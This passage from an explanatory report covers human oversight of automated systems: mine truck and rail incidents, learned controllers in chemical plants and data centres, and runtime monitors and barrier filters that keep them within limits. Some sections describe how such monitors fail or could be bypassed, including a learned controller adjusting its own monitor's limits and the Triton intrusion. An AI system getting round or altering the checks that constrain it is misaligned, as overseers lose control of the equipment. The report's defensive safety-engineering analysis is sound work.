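Practice in manual control is the oldest answer to the problem Bainbridge described, and it is probably still necessary. Airlines and shipping companies already use simulators for this, and operators could also steer by hand in quiet water for part of each week. Nobody yet knows how much practice a remote operator needs. An afternoon's experiment cannot measure how much a skill fades over two years, and navigators and gamers scored equally, which suggests that a traditional licence may not be the right measure either. Practice should include transfers of control, because the crew of the *John S. McCain* failed at the transfer, before they needed to steer around anything.

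### What a late override is worth

An override prevents an accident only if the person notices the danger, acts in time and does the right thing. Plant engineers assume that an operator with ten minutes to respond will fail one time in ten. In the NTNU model, a supervisor with 20 seconds fails to take over adequately about four times in five. A safeguard that unreliable should get almost no credit in a ship's safety case, even if the law requires it and the button works.

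The right to override is much more useful against slow errors than against fast ones. A supervisor has time to correct a poor route, a drifting position or software that turns late for every tanker, provided that an independent source of information reveals the problem. On the *Royal Majesty*, a second receiver for the autopilot to compare with the first would have helped more than a faster way to take the wheel.

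The ship has to keep itself safe after a fast error until the operator is ready to take control, and an owner can test how long that takes. If nearly all of a centre's operators take control properly within 4 minutes, and alerts wait 4.5 minutes on average, the ship must be able to stay safe on its own for at least 8.5 minutes, and for longer when several alerts come together. A ship that cannot do that in a busy strait needs an officer on the bridge there, or an operator with no other ships to watch.

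## What have mines learned from driverless trucks and trains?

A driverless mine truck that needs help can stop and wait, and it is usually safe where it stands, unlike a drifting ship. Partly for that reason, mines have let software drive whole fleets. Nordqvist (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, reports that the Chinese company CiDi has a fleet of more than 1,700 vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. In the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia, about 80% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks were driverless by around 2024. Its competitor Fortescue had more than 220 autonomous trucks, drill rigs and light vehicles, according to Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*. At the Roy Hill mine in the same region, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction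 Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

### How a driverless truck gets its orders

A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, over the same few roads all day. In a typical autonomous fleet, a central computer holds a map of those roads and assigns each truck a path. It also reserves the stretch of road ahead of each truck, and no other driverless truck may enter that stretch until the first has left it. Each truck follows its path using satellite positioning. If its own sensors detect an obstacle, it brakes without needing approval.

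The clear road ahead has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance, which on level ground is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate of slowing. Suppose a truck travels at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), its brakes act after one second, and it then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 42 metres. If rain halves the grip, it needs 73 metres, and to stop within the original 42 it would have to be travelling at no more than 30 km/h.

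People still work among the driverless trucks. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that excavators had human operators in 2024 because no manufacturer had automated loading. Water carts and light vehicles also use the same roads as the trucks. Fortescue allows only trained people and specially equipped vehicles into its autonomous zones. The equipment lets the central computer track each vehicle and draw a "safety bubble" around it, which the trucks must not enter. Before anyone works on foot, the mine can close part of the map so that no truck is routed through it.

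The division of decisions varies from mine to mine, but it commonly looks like this:

| Decision | Who takes it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for an obstacle | Truck | Whether something is in the way |
| Assign a path, reserve the road | Central computer | Where every truck and fitted vehicle is |
| Open a road, lower the speed limit | Control-room operator | What the road is like on the ground |
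| Declare an area clear | Person in the pit | Where everyone on foot is |
| Restart a truck after a fault | Control-room operator, after the all-clear | Why it stopped and who is near it |

The control-room operator depends on other people for most of the facts in the right-hand column, and may work in an office in Perth, about 1,000 kilometres from the pit.

### A road that existed only on the map

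WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-time collision between a driverless truck and a water cart at an open-pit mine. A control-room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to the excavator. The intersection was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a display that could show the truck's path, but did not realise that the truck was about to turn and swerved too late. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

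The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not prevent the collision. With the brakes in the example above, it would have needed 6.6 seconds to stop. A cart approaching at the same speed would cover 73 metres in that time, so the truck would have had to react when the two were 115 metres apart. At that distance, an oncoming vehicle looks like ordinary traffic. WorkSafe WA, the state's mine safety regulator, criticised how the mine planned and assigned roads in its control system. The collision was mainly the result of human error, because someone had changed the map and nobody had made the matching change on the ground.

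Weather can also make a map wrong. In March 2019, at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine, an empty driverless truck skidded on a wet road into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was doing about 14 km/h and the loaded one 27, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, and nobody was hurt. The rain had come so suddenly that BHP had not restricted the fleet's speed. The regulator ordered improvements and stressed that control-room operators must verify local conditions.

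The trucks were following a speed limit set for dry roads, so the fault lay mostly in the traffic rules. A human driver who felt the wheels slip would slow down before anyone issued a restriction. A truck that measured wheel slip could do the same if it had the authority to reduce its speed. A mine could grant that authority and lose only some production when a truck slowed down unnecessarily.

### Who may restart a stopped truck?

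In 2021 a trailer that provided wireless coverage for a mine's driverless trucks broke down, and two of the trucks stopped. Two operators went out to drive them away by hand. Staff believed every truck in the area had lost its connection and could not move, so they had the other vehicles nearby switched off.

In fact, the two trucks were still connected. They had stopped because vehicles near them had lost contact, and the system was holding the trucks outside a safety bubble. As the operators approached the trucks, someone switched off the last of those vehicles. The bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns twice, then drove forward. One operator got into the cab of one truck and took control, and the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

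DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the same state regulator under an earlier name, explains that the trucks were in "exception" mode, ready to resume, and not in the suspended mode that makes them safe to approach. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not notice them. The trucks also failed to detect a person about to climb aboard. Still, the restart itself followed the design, which let trucks resume once an obstacle disappeared from the system. That rule works when a vehicle drives away but fails when somebody switches the vehicle off, because that also removes it from the system.

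A similar restart damaged an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland in August 2023. When communications failed, the excavator's operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was walking back. A truck that had been waiting to load began reversing, and the operator could not move the excavator's arm in time. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that no equipment was defective, which suggests the problem lay in the rules for restarting. In its *Incident periodical* (2023), the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asks mines whether they require contact with every operator before a restart and whether an excavator should be able to signal that its seat is empty.

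Plant engineers settled this question long ago by keeping equipment shut down after a safety trip until someone resets it. Mines have a reason to resist doing the same, because wireless networks drop out far more often than gas vessels overpressurise. If a dropout stops 30 trucks and a proper check takes two minutes per truck, one controller needs an hour to restart them all, and will be tempted to clear them all at once. A compromise would let a truck restart by itself only if the system had tracked every nearby vehicle throughout the stop. That rule would have kept the two trucks still in 2021, and probably the truck at Goonyella. It would not protect someone on foot without a transmitter. Jason Hill, a mining union representative, wants a stricter rule that would stop any vehicle from operating while a worker is on the ground in the area.

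### Western Australia's code

The regulator's main guidance is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It is a code of practice, so a mine operator who follows it will usually satisfy the law, and a court may use it to decide what precautions were reasonably practicable. Operators may use another method that is at least as safe. An operator introducing driverless equipment at an existing mine should submit an addendum to the mine's project management plan, covering matters such as the system's limits, its backups and the places where crewed and driverless vehicles meet.

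The code divides the work between system builders, who must explain what risks remain in their product, and system operators, who must account for those risks when they run the mine. It recommends keeping driverless and crewed vehicles apart where possible, with separate roads for light vehicles. Equipment should shut down to a safe condition when parts of the system fail. The mine should be at least as safe as one with human drivers, even after it loses communications.

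The code's reporting rules, like those for trips, treat failures to stop more severely than failures to start. A mine must report a truck that fails to stop on command or starts without an "all clear", but not one that fails to move. The code also lists the risk of restarting a truck remotely without enough awareness of its surroundings. It does not specify who should give the all clear, so each mine has to decide this in its own procedures.

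For technical design, the code refers to other standards, including IEC 61508, which defines safety integrity levels, and ISO 17757, which covers the safety of autonomous earth-moving machines. The International Organization for Standardization was still drafting ISO 17757 in 2015. The code's drafting group and the ISO committee held a joint workshop in 2014 to keep the two documents consistent.

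The code has gaps. It excludes trains and remote operations centres, although controllers in Perth help to run the trucks. Its only guidance on rain is a general suggestion to stop operating in adverse weather, as Mining Technology noted after the Jimblebar collision. The regulator was reviewing the code in about 2024 to reflect newer law and technology, but WorkSafe WA's web page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, updated in February 2025, still gave the aims of the 2015 version. WorkSafe WA has a separate code for all mine traffic, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (last updated in August 2026), which covers the design and upkeep of haul roads.

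Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in the state, has defended regulation based on each mine's own risk assessment, because detailed rules could hold back better technology. That is a good argument against detailed rules for sensors and braking methods, but a weaker one against a rule for restarts, because nearly the same failure has now occurred in two states and inspectors could easily check a simple requirement.

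### The brakes that let go after an hour

BHP's ore train M02712 had a driver, but nobody was aboard when it ran away on 5 November 2018. It was nearly three kilometres long and weighed 42,500 tonnes. The fullest account is *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), by the ATSB, Australia's national transport safety investigator.

On a conventional train, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, and a loss of pressure applies them. BHP had added an electronic system that controls the brakes on all the cars at once through a cable, while the pipe stays full of air. At 3.38 am a connector in the cable came apart near the front of the train. The electronic system applied the brakes, and the train stopped on a downhill slope. The brake controllers on the cars behind the failed connector were running on batteries. To save power, their designers had made them shut down after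 an hour, which would return control of the brakes to the air pipe. Since the pipe was still full, the brakes would then release.

The driver could have prevented this by moving a handle to its emergency position, which empties the pipe. BHP had added that step to its instructions in 2017 without clearly explaining why it mattered, and nine of the 14 drivers who had to use the procedure left it out. The driver of M02712 also left it out, and climbed down in the dark to set the handbrakes on 268 cars. A crew sent to help began work on the wrong train. At 4.38 the brakes released on most of the cars, and the train started to roll.

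An automatic protection system detected the movement and requested braking, then did so again when the train passed a red signal and when it went too fast. Each request went through the electronic brake system, which could no longer reach most of the cars. The protection system could not empty the brake pipe itself. BHP told investigators that it had chosen this arrangement to manage other problems, including derailments. The safety system therefore depended on the equipment whose failure it was supposed to cover, a dependence that designers of a gas plant's trip work to avoid.

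After the accident, BHP required drivers to complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab. These checks should catch most forgotten steps, but a valve that the protection system could open itself would not depend on anyone remembering to act.

### Authority to wreck a train

The controllers, who were in Perth, expected the protection system to stop the train, and when it didn't, they expected the climb towards Woodstock to stop it. The train reached 162 km/h before the climb slowed it, then gained speed again on the far side. About half an hour after their first response, the controllers accepted that it was not going to stop and told the drivers of trains ahead to get down and move to safety. At 5.20 they set the points at a crossover so that the train would leave the rails. The train reached the crossover six minutes later at 144 km/h, after a run of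 about 91 kilometres. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and two kilometres of track, and injured nobody.

BHP's rules told a controller who learned of a runaway to take any action necessary to protect trains, workers and the public. That authority was broad enough to cover destroying a train, and the controllers used it well in the end. But by then the train had crossed, at about 128 km/h, a road open to the public. At the speed it was travelling when it derailed, it would have reached Port Hedland in another 50 minutes.

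It was reasonable to leave this decision to a person, because there was time, the action was irreversible, and someone had to consider who might be standing near the crossover. The controllers lost time because there was no agreed point at which to derail the train. A railway could set one in advance, for instance by requiring controllers to use a particular crossover if a runaway passes a given signal. The plan should also include warning neighbouring railways. BHP did not warn the other companies whose railways cross its line on bridges, and a derailment could have damaged the bridges.

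Remote authority may also have caused a collision in May 2024, when one of Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains ran into a broken-down train about 80 kilometres from Karratha. The Mining and Energy Union blames an "on-site" override, meant for trains with people driving, which it says should never have been sent to a driverless train. According to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*, the union also says that the command went to the wrong train, while Rio Tinto maintains that its signalling, software and procedures are safe. The union says the company has since suspended the override. Australia's Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reported that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) did not take up the case, but the national rail regulator continued to investigate. The cause therefore remains disputed. If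 the union is right, the software should have rejected an override that was not meant for driverless trains.

### Are driverless trucks safer?

Driverless trucks and trains remove some well-documented dangers. In the first eight months of 2023, Queensland's coal mines filed 25 reports of collisions or unplanned movements of heavy equipment that mentioned a microsleep, and 80% of the workers involved were driving dump trucks. Another 31 incidents involved distracted operators. In July 2026 a passenger in a light vehicle died in a collision with a crewed haul truck before dawn, according to RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026), though the cause was not yet known. A train driver who ran into a stationary ore train in March 2024 had been sleeping badly, according to ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024).

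These counts do not give an accident rate, because they come without the number of trucks or hours worked. The companies' own figures give the distance travelled but not the number of collisions. *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* (Burton, 2019) reports that a driverless Fortescue truck ran into a parked one at low speed in February 2019, and that the company said the autonomous system had not failed. That same month, Burton reported Fortescue's statement that its driverless trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012. Calculating an accident rate from that distance would require a count of all collisions, including those that the company attributes to people.

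Even a good rate would be hard to interpret. Two driverless trucks can collide without hurting a driver, so injuries can fall even if collisions do not. A mine that automates its trucks usually also tracks its light vehicles and restricts who may enter, which would make human drivers safer too. Mining companies also probably automate their easier sites first. The Western Australian code describes large, continuous operations as the best candidates and warns that complex orebodies may be difficult.

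A fair test of the software would count every collision per kilometre and compare that rate with human drivers' on equally well-controlled roads. A mine deciding whether to automate would instead want to know the injuries per million tonnes moved. That figure should include injuries to people who walk up to stopped driverless trucks to recover them, a job a conventional fleet hardly needs.

### A site with a gate

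Mines can track almost everything that moves because they can turn away any vehicle without a transmitter. They also own the roads, so they can widen a bend or close a junction that the software handles badly. Shipowners, by contrast, cannot keep fishing boats and yachts out of a sea lane or change the shape of a strait.

Even on closed sites, the incidents mostly involved people who were supposed to be there. The water-cart driver had a display, and the excavator operator at Goonyella routinely worked alongside driverless trucks. In New South Wales, a semi-autonomous dozer collided with a crewed excavator after the two operators had talked but failed to establish where all the dozers were, according to NSW Resources' *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator*. Coordination can fail even between software and trained workers on a closed site, so a good record there is weak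 evidence of how the software will perform around people who aren't trained to work with it.

The mines' record would apply better to a port that, like a mine, kept untracked traffic out, by reserving a channel for tracked vessels while an autonomous ship passes through. Farther out at sea, the most useful thing to borrow from mines is their rules for restarting. A ship that has held its position through a lost link should not set off again just because the link has returned. A small boat may have come alongside in the meantime, and its crew may know as little about what the ship will do next as the operator walking back to the excavator knew about the truck.

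## How much control do learning systems hold in plants, and what keeps them within limits?

Process plants are even more closed to outside traffic than mines, which makes them a natural place to try out controllers that learn. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from practice on a simulator. Engineers choose what it practises and how to score it, but they don't write its rules and may be unable to explain a particular action.

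A plant can let such a controller advise an operator, change setpoints within fixed bounds, or drive the valves directly. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, divides its AI products in nearly the same way. When the software changes only setpoints, the ordinary controllers still move the valves, so an odd command reaches the process through equipment that engineers already understand. When the software drives the valves, nothing smooths its commands unless someone adds a check.

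Fixed bounds on setpoints usually apply to one value at a time, so they can allow unsafe combinations. For example, software might be allowed to run a reactor at 80 to 100 °C and 5 to 8 bar. Each range could be sensible by itself, but the solvent would boil at 100 °C and 5 bar.

### From advice to control

In November 2026, the chemical company Evonik described an advice-only system at its plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Among other tasks, it helps separate 1-butene from very similar hydrocarbons. Past records cover only some of the states a plant can reach, so engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The software reads live data and recommends on a dashboard how to run the plant, but an operator makes the final decision. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by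 about 6%, and the team thinks a reduction of 9 to 18% is possible in the long run.

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, also began with a system that gave operators recommendations for cooling data centres. Operators learned from it, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which sends commands to the cooling equipment without waiting for an operator.

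Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors in the data centre, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that break limits the operators set. It then picks the remaining action that should use the least energy. The data centre's local control system checks the command against its own limits before carrying it out.

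Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and conventional on-site rules then take over. If the software breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Google also kept the software within a narrow operating range at first, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, cooling efficiency was 12% better than past performance at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

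### Two valves in Yokkaichi

Software at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, sets valves directly. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR and is now part of ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or a sudden change in temperature upset the balance, and conventional automatic controllers could not compensate for these disturbances.

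The new controller uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to favour those that score well. Engineers trained it on a simulator of the plant, then compared its choices with past records and live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with them. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, adds that the engineers went back to training if they found a model's behaviour hard to explain. For the next six months, operators read the proposed valve settings and typed in those they accepted.

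The software was given control of the valves only after that. It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and in that time no one had to take over and every batch met specification. Operators working by hand would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustment over the same period. Rules limited what the software could command, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control. The plant's alarms and emergency shutdown stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

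Some operators were still nervous. A member of the plant's staff recalls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several of them phoned during the trial to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it but apparently were not sure they had the authority. The platforms that kept pumping towards Piper Alpha had the same problem. A plant can prevent this by telling operators in advance that they may stop the software without asking permission or giving a reason.

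The companies adopted the controller permanently after about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to hold the column's level. According to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

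These results, like Google's and Evonik's, come from companies that use or sell the technology, and the baselines differ too much to rank them. Four years of results from one column are still good evidence about that column, but weaker evidence about a process that reacts faster or has a less accurate simulator.

### Several controllers in one gas plant

At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers jointly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with amine, a solvent that the plant regenerates with steam. Yokogawa and the plant's owner, Aramco, trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, until they controlled the core process. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports early results of 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far less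 manual intervention, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

When several controllers run a unit, each may react to what the others have just done, so two of them could keep countering each other's corrections. Training them together can remove this behaviour, but only to the extent that the simulator reproduces how one part of the unit affects the next.

Learned control is also becoming an ordinary product. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, that includes AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). In June, Honeywell introduced a system meant to run control rooms autonomously for the petrochemical company Borouge International (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026).

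| System | What the software does | What operators can do | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evonik, 2026 | Recommends how to run the plant | Accept or ignore the advice | Ordinary plant controls |
| Google, 2016 | Recommends cooling actions | Vet each one and carry it out | Ordinary cooling controls |
| Google, 2018 | Sends commands every five minutes | Leave AI control at any time | Two sets of limits, automatic fallback |
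| Yokkaichi, since 2022 | Sets two valves | Stop the software, return to conventional control | Rule-based limits, interlocks, emergency shutdown |
| Fadhili, 2025 | Controls acid gas removal | Intervene by hand | Safety functions of the existing control system |

### A simple guard for a complicated controller

Nobody can test a learned controller in every state a plant might reach. *Runtime assurance* addresses this problem by putting a simple, verified monitor between the controller and the equipment. The monitor blocks or replaces any command that would break a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor works the same way whatever is inside the controller. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again.

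Take a tank with a floor area of 10 m², in which the liquid must not rise above 5 m. A learned controller adjusts the inlet valve. Net inflow, meaning inflow minus outflow, can reach 0.1 m³ per second, which raises the level by a centimetre every second. At each check, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as opening the valve further.
2. The monitor predicts the level at the next check if the valve obeys.
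3. If the predicted state is safe, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it discards the command and gives the valve to a backup controller, which simply closes it.

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its switching rule as a formula, which amounts to

command sent = proposed command, if the predicted next state is safe; backup command, if not

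Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that a limit allows from the smaller set of safe states, in which the system can still keep to the limit. Suppose the tank's limit is 5 m and its inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, during which the level can rise 20 centimetres. At 4.9 m with full inflow, the tank is within its limit, but the level may reach 5.1 m before the valve has shut. The safe region therefore ends at 4.8 m. If the monitor checks every ten seconds, the level can rise 10 centimetres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 4.7 m.

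It also needs a rule for switching back. If the learned controller regained the valve as soon as the level fell to 4.69 m, the two controllers might swap control every few seconds. Handing back control only below 4.5 m would prevent that, and so would requiring a manual reset, as after a trip. Because of all this caution, the plant hardly ever uses the top 30 centimetres of its tank. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that quick, precomputed switching rules tend to have this drawback. Their guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the calculations behind them.

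A monitor can also guard against a human controller's failures. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would have done the same for a distracted pilot, because it responds to the aircraft's path towards the ground, whatever the pilot's condition.

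### An allowance that shrinks as the tank fills

Switching to a backup is abrupt. A *barrier condition* instead trims each command by only as much as safety requires. Let x stand for the state of the system, and choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the general theory. In its simplest form, the filter permits only actions for which

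dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer picks. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as the edge comes closer, and at the edge it may not shrink at all.

For the tank, h is 5 minus the level in metres. A net inflow of q cubic metres per second raises the level by q/10 metres per second, so dh/dt is −q/10. With α at 0.01 per second and the level at 4.5 m, the condition becomes

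−q/10 ≥ −0.01 × 0.5

q ≤ 0.05 m³ per second

| Level (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest net inflow allowed (m³ per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 4.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 (the tank must drain) |

If the learned controller asks for 0.03 at 4.5 m, it gets 0.03. If it asks for 0.08, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition and sends 0.05. A constant net inflow of 0.05 would fill the tank to the limit in 100 seconds. A controller that always uses its full allowance leaves a margin of

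h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

which is 18 centimetres after 100 seconds and 2.5 centimetres after 300, and never reaches zero. The last row of the table is useful when a disturbance has already pushed the level too high, because the same condition then brings it back.

A larger α gives the controller more freedom but needs faster equipment. With α at 0.1, the filter would allow 0.5 m³ per second at 4.5 m, if the pipes could carry that much. If commands then took ten seconds to reach the valve, the tank would reach its limit before the inflow began to fall.

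### Errors in the model

The guarantee is proved only for a model of the tank, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. Some deviations do little harm here. If the tank's area is really 8 m², the level rises 25% faster than the filter assumes, but the allowance still falls to zero at 5 m.

A leak that the filter's calculation omits is worse. Suppose 0.01 m³ per second seeps past the inlet valve. When the level reaches 5 m, the filter permits no more inflow, but the leak continues. The level rises to 5.1 m, where the filter requires just enough drainage to balance the leak. If the tank has no working drain, it keeps filling. An engineer who knew leaks of this size were possible could subtract that amount from every allowance, which would stop the rise at 5 m.

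### The tower that looked nearly empty

A level sensor that reads 20 centimetres low would let the tank fill to 5.2 m. A margin helps here too. If the engineer sets the filter's limit at 4.8 m, the allowance at a reading of 4.5 m drops from 0.05 to 0.03 m³ per second, and the true level stays below 5 m. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) studies how to make barrier functions robust when a controller has only an uncertain estimate of the state. But a margin covers only errors up to a known size. If the sensor sticks at 4.5 m, the filter keeps allowing the tank to fill, with or without the margin. At the original allowance of 0.05 m³ per second, the tank reaches 5 m in 100 seconds.

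On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower about 170 feet tall. They fed liquid into it for about three hours with the outlet valve closed. The level transmitter covered only about the bottom nine feet. The US Chemical Safety Board found that by early afternoon the liquid stood at about 158 feet, while the transmitter showed about eight feet and slowly falling. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. Liquid flowed over the top of the tower and out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

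A barrier filter that relied on that transmitter would not have helped, because the reading was falling as the tower filled and the filter would have raised the allowance. A second transmitter of the same type, with the same calibration, might well have given the same wrong reading.

The flow meters gave better information. They showed liquid going in and none coming out, so the tower had to be filling. The control-room display showed inflow and outflow on different screens, which the investigators criticised. A monitor that kept a running total of both would have given a different result from the transmitter long before the tower was full, and could have stopped the feed because of that disagreement alone. Flow meters drift too, so a total kept over weeks would be useless, but drift could not plausibly explain three hours of feed with no outflow.

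### Limits that are missing or in conflict

A filter enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. Learned controllers are more likely than people to create conditions those limits don't cover, because they are good at finding unusual ways to run equipment. Google's software learned to make colder water than normal in winter, which saved energy and surprised the operators. Water that is too cold can freeze in an exposed pipe, and a filter would prevent this only if an engineer had set a lower temperature limit. In the Yokkaichi review, engineers sent back models whose behaviour they found hard to explain. This kind of review is slow and depends on judgement, but it can reveal a missing limit, which an automatic filter cannot do.

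Two limits that are sensible separately can also leave no permitted action when combined. Suppose the tank is at 4.9 m and receives 0.03 m³ per second from a process that cannot stop at once. Its barrier condition allows a net inflow of 0.01 m³ per second, so it must pass at least 0.02 to the next tank. That tank is identical and at the same level, but its outlet is closed, so it can accept only 0.01. No flow between the tanks satisfies both conditions. The designers have to decide beforehand which limit to relax, or give the filter authority to shut down the upstream process while the tanks still have room. Choosing which limit to relax is easy if one tank holds water and the other acid. The choice shouldn't be left to the optimisation software's default behaviour when its equations have no solution.

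### What the backup has to do

Google's data centres can fall back on conventional rules that run the cooling without the AI. The backup in Yokkaichi is weaker. The staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, but conventional automation never controlled those two valves. Normal operation means a person adjusting them every 15 minutes, about 35,000 times a year, and the operators have had little reason to practise since 2022. Running the column by hand for a day each month would show whether they still can, though it would use some extra steam.

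Other processes have no resting state. Some chemical reactions produce heat and go faster as they get hotter. Closing the feed valve doesn't stop the reaction already under way, and stopping the cooling pump speeds it up. The backup must keep cooling the reactor, with a pump and a power supply that don't fail along with the main ones. If a plant can't provide that, even a perfect monitor has no useful backup to switch to, and the learned controller needs a much narrower range of permitted actions from the start.

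### Keeping the guard out of reach

In 2017 intruders installed malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The software could change how the safety controllers behaved. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and an investigation then uncovered the intrusion. An attacker who controlled both the process and its safety system could have driven the process past a limit and prevented the automatic shutdown.

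The safety system was a separate set of equipment, but intruders could reach it over a network. A monitor that runs on the same computer as a learned controller is even more exposed, because one intruder or one faulty update can alter both. Google's arrangement offers some protection, because one set of limits is in the cloud with the AI and a second is in the local control system. Someone who took over the cloud program could delete the first set, but the local system would still block commands that broke the second. In Yokkaichi, the interlocks and emergency shutdown predate the AI and do not depend on it.

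Owners will be tempted to weaken this separation for good commercial reasons. For example, a learned controller could save more energy if it could adjust the monitor's limits to suit the weather. It is safer to let data flow one way, so that the controller can read the limits but only a person can change them. The kind of safety controller attacked at the Saudi plant in 2017 has a physical key switch that can block changes to its program, but staff had reportedly left the switch set to allow changes.

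## What do the rules for industrial machinery and plants require?

The law sets some limits on how much authority plant owners can give a learned controller. The European Union has two relevant laws, and their rules on AI take effect in stages up to August 2028. Security agencies and standards bodies have also published advice that owners anywhere can use.

Suppose a chemical reactor runs at 90 °C. To speed up production, software may raise the temperature setpoint by up to 2 °C without approval. If the reactor reaches 100 °C, an independent safety system stops the feed and turns on emergency cooling.

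A two-degree increase is often harmless, but it can be more than the cooling can handle. If the reaction doubles in speed for every 10 °C, it gives off 15% more heat at 92 °C than at 90 °C. With cooling water at 70 °C, the gap between reactor and water grows from 20 degrees to 22, so the same flow of water removes only 10% more heat. The ordinary temperature controller has to make up the difference with more water or colder water. It can't do that if the cooling is already at its maximum on a hot afternoon, and the reactor keeps getting hotter until the trip stops it.

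### Advice from nine agencies

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, nine agencies, including CISA, from seven countries say that humans remain responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of equipment and the people near it. They urge caution where AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise owners to limit such control when no human is in the loop.

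The reactor software influences control directly, since a new setpoint soon moves the cooling valve. If it adjusted the setpoint every five minutes, an operator would have to approve up to 288 changes a day and would soon stop reading them. The agencies' advice suits larger and rarer changes better. One of them, the US National Security Agency, asks more narrowly for a human in the loop in "critical decisions" (NSA (2025)), but doesn't explain which decisions are critical.

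The agencies say that owners should add points at which a person steps in when AI changes control logic, the program that turns a measurement into a valve position. These points should be based on safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state. Moving a setpoint doesn't change the logic, but the same idea would work for the reactor. The software could move the setpoint without approval while two thermometers agreed to within 1 °C, and would need approval when they didn't.

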